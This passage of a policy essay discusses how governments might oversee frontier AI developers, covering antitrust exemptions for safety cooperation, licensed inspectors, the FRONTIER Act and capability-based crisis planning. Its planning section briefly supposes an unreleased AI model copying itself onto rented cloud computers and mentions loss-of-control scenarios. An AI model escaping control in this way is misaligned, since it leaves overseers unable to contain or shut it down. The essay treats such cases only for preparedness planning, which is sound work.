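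Supporters of an exemption can also point to a lack of official guidance. In December 2024 the competition agencies withdrew their guidelines on cooperation between rivals, and they had not replaced them by the summer of 2026. Earlier in 2026, senators had secured a narrow exemption for AI companies in the annual defence bill (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*). The proposal, from Jim Banks and Adam Schiff, would cover sharing information about loss of control over AI systems, cyber and biological threats, and Chinese attempts to steal data (Asianet Newsable, *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety*). This is closer to the 1998 protection for Y2K information than to permission for companies to slow AI development together.

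Current and former competition officials mostly thought existing law was enough. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* quotes Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, as saying that regulation combined with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning it would protect the leading companies from newcomers. Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's competition division, offered to meet any developer with a concrete concern. Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the division, argued that the law does not prohibit genuine cooperation on safety. OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, also said the company's safety talks with Anthropic and Google DeepMind needed no waiver.

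Woodward also mentioned a 2014 policy statement in which the agencies said that sharing technical information about cyberattacks was unlikely to break competition law. A similar statement could cover jailbreaks, incident reports and defensive techniques. It would limit only the agencies' own prosecutions. Private plaintiffs could still sue, though courts might find the statement persuasive. Most of the competition experts consulted for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption, but many wanted guidance. The Chamber is a business lobby and did not name the experts, but their answers did not simply match what the largest AI companies wanted.

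One of these experts warned that existing law may not be enough, because the Supreme Court has arguably barred courts from excusing a loss of competition on the grounds that it improves safety. If so, companies can already share threat information but would risk violating antitrust law by agreeing to limit how fast they develop AI. Congress could solve this by setting the limit for every developer itself, because companies would then not need to agree among themselves. Amodei has called regulation of all American frontier developers the most effective way to slow progress.

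### Three ways to oversee developers

Supporters of close voluntary partnership argue mainly that it is fast. Amodei wrote in September that laws take time, so companies should set standards together while Congress works on legislation, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. Officials can also change a voluntary agreement when the technology changes, and a willing company can show them things that legislators would not have thought to demand. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei adds that good safety practices spread through competition for staff, because other companies become more interested in a practice when recruits tell them it was why they chose Anthropic.

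The main objection to applying these lessons to advanced AI comes from the companies' own employees. In July 2026, senior staff from several leading developers signed a statement that described "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development and asked the government to support a global effort. A company under that pressure may stop cooperating once cooperation puts it at a competitive disadvantage. Between September and November, OpenAI had already reduced what it offered outside evaluators.

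A government with its own experts and a legal right of access would not depend on a company's goodwill. The Gulf spill supports this approach because oversight improved once scientists could demand data and officials could refuse permission. In June, Amodei called for mandatory testing for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). His November proposals added embedded evaluators and speed limits to keep AI systems from fully taking over the work of improving themselves.

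But a government can misuse such powers, or use them before it understands the problem. In June 2026 officials gave Anthropic 90 minutes to withdraw two models and never published the technical case for doing so. A law could require written reasons and a quick appeal, and Anthropic's idea of going through a federal court would provide both. The court process might be too slow for an emergency, unless officials could act first and defend the decision within days.

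The third approach is for the government to license private bodies to inspect developers. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in July 2026, would create an under secretary of commerce to issue the licences. Developers would have to publish information about their models, plan for severe risks, report incidents and accept reviews by the licensed bodies (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The commerce secretary could suspend development that posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". Private bodies can pay higher salaries than a government department, and officials would have to supervise only a few inspectors instead of examining every model in detail.

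The inspectors might serve the developers instead of the public. US Investigative Services cut corners on background checks under a government contract that rewarded speed. An opinion article in The American Conservative, *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*, alleges that METR has ties to Anthropic's leaders through one of METR's funders. Whether or not that is right, such ties will be common among inspectors, because few people know enough about AI to do the work. The government could assign inspectors to developers and pay them from a levy on the industry, so that no developer chose or paid its own inspector. It would still need its own experts to notice a poor inspection. Licensing reduces the number of specialists a government needs, but a government with almost none could not make it work.

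A weak licensing system could also leave a gap in the law, because the wider legislative package would, for three years, override state laws on how companies build AI models. In September the FRONTIER Act's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, was hoping for a committee hearing in November.

### Planning for an AI crisis

Governments often rank dangers by likelihood and impact and then prepare for those at the top of the list. Flu topped Britain's risk register from 2008 to 2020, but the plans did not account for the spread of Covid-19 by people without symptoms. In *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) propose asking what a government would need to be able to do in many different crises. For example, if an unreleased AI model copied itself onto rented cloud computers, who would notice, which agency would take charge, and could anyone order the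 cloud company to shut the model down?

Their method has four steps:

1. Planners choose scenarios from four classes of threat: cyberattacks, biological attacks, loss of control and concentration of power. Three yes-or-no features, such as whether someone intended the harm, give 2³ = 8 combinations in each class, and planners find a scenario for every one.
2. They list capabilities, each made up of an action and a target, such as containing a model that is already in use.
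3. For each capability and scenario, they ask whether the capability applies, whether the government could use it in time, and whether anything else could replace it. They then score its effectiveness and its side effects from 1 to 3.
4. They apply a decision rule. A "no-regret" rule, for instance, counts the scenarios in which a capability applies, scores at least 2 for effectiveness and scores no more than 2 for side effects.

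In a pilot that compared 13 capabilities for responding to AI crises, mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top under most ranking rules. The order changed when the researchers counted only capabilities that could stop a crisis outright. Mobilising institutions could do so in 4 per cent of scenarios, and containing models already in use could do so in 32 per cent. Some loss-of-control scenarios needed 12 of the 13 capabilities, so the whole response could fail if one of those 12 were missing.

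These results are too thin to guide spending. The researchers rated only 13 of their 65 capabilities, gave each at most two ratings, and did the rating themselves. Britain and the United States already use similar methods for other emergencies, which shows that the methods are feasible but not that they improve the response. The choice of scenarios can also skew a list of capabilities. Twelve of the 15 scenarios behind one national list in the United States involved terrorism, and the list leaned towards that threat.

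Mengesha separately proposes a Scenario Response Registry, in which a public authority would publish crisis scenarios and developers, cloud companies, infrastructure operators and government agencies would each file a response plan. Each plan would state what would make the organization act, what it would do and what resources it had set aside. For instance, a cloud company might promise to suspend a customer's account within an hour of a confirmed escape. The authority would compare the plans and look for gaps, such as two companies each expecting the other to act first. Companies with good plans could gain access to public computing power or government contracts, and a company that failed to act as promised could lose a bond.

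The evidence for the registry is indirect. Mengesha cites experiments in which people had to contribute money to avoid a shared disaster. Cooperation collapsed when they did not know how much would be enough, even among people who wanted to cooperate. Countries have also agreed on procedures for reporting outbreaks and classifying nuclear accidents. But a filed plan can be worthless, as was BP's claim that its contractors could recover nearly 500,000 barrels of oil a day. The authority would need to test the plans in realistic exercises, some of them unannounced.

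Developers could agree on some of this among themselves, and the scale for rating jailbreaks that Anthropic and others began drafting in 2026 is a start. The experts whom Gekker and colleagues consulted ranked sharing information about threats and incidents second in importance among security priorities, and joint response plans third in cost-effectiveness. These rankings are opinions rather than measured results, and some of the paper's authors work for companies that sell AI security services, a conflict of interest that the paper discloses in detail. Filing plans with a public authority would be legally safer than exchanging them directly, because competitors should not privately agree on plans to delay a release.

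### Where historical analogies mislead

British ministers have twice named the Vaccine Taskforce as a model for an AI taskforce, and the same comparison could be made with Operation Warp Speed. The officials running both programmes knew what they wanted to buy. Large trials could show whether a vaccine worked, and a regulator separate from the buying team checked the results. There is no equivalent trial for showing that a frontier model is safe. The vaccine programmes also aimed to get products to the public sooner, whereas much of the argument over AI in 2026 was about whether to slow down.

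The analogy works better for narrow tools whose results officials can test, such as software that repairs security flaws. A government could pay for several approaches at once and promise to buy the ones that worked. It could do something similar for research on controlling AI systems, but the approaches might all fail for the same reason. Britain's vaccine portfolio carried a similar risk because most of the vaccines relied on the same protein.

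Lehane compared the developers' safety talks with aviation, where competitors have cooperated for decades, according to TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety*. But aircraft makers cooperate under regulators who must approve a new aircraft before it carries passengers and can ground it afterwards, so the comparison supports legal powers at least as much as voluntary talks. Another difference is that investigators can usually examine a crashed plane, while a dangerous ability in an AI model may stay hidden until someone uses it.

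Cimino cited the Atomic Energy Act as a precedent for letting federal law on AI override state law. But nuclear operators need a federal licence and face federal inspectors. Cimino accepted that Congress should override the states only if it passes a very strong federal standard, and no such standard existed when Anthropic circulated its draft.

Y2K could mislead people in the opposite direction, because those who think the repairs were a waste may expect AI warnings to prove unfounded too. But Y2K was a known fault with a fixed date, and nobody was trying to make it worse. Attackers can adapt to AI safeguards, and a year without incidents would not show that the danger had passed.
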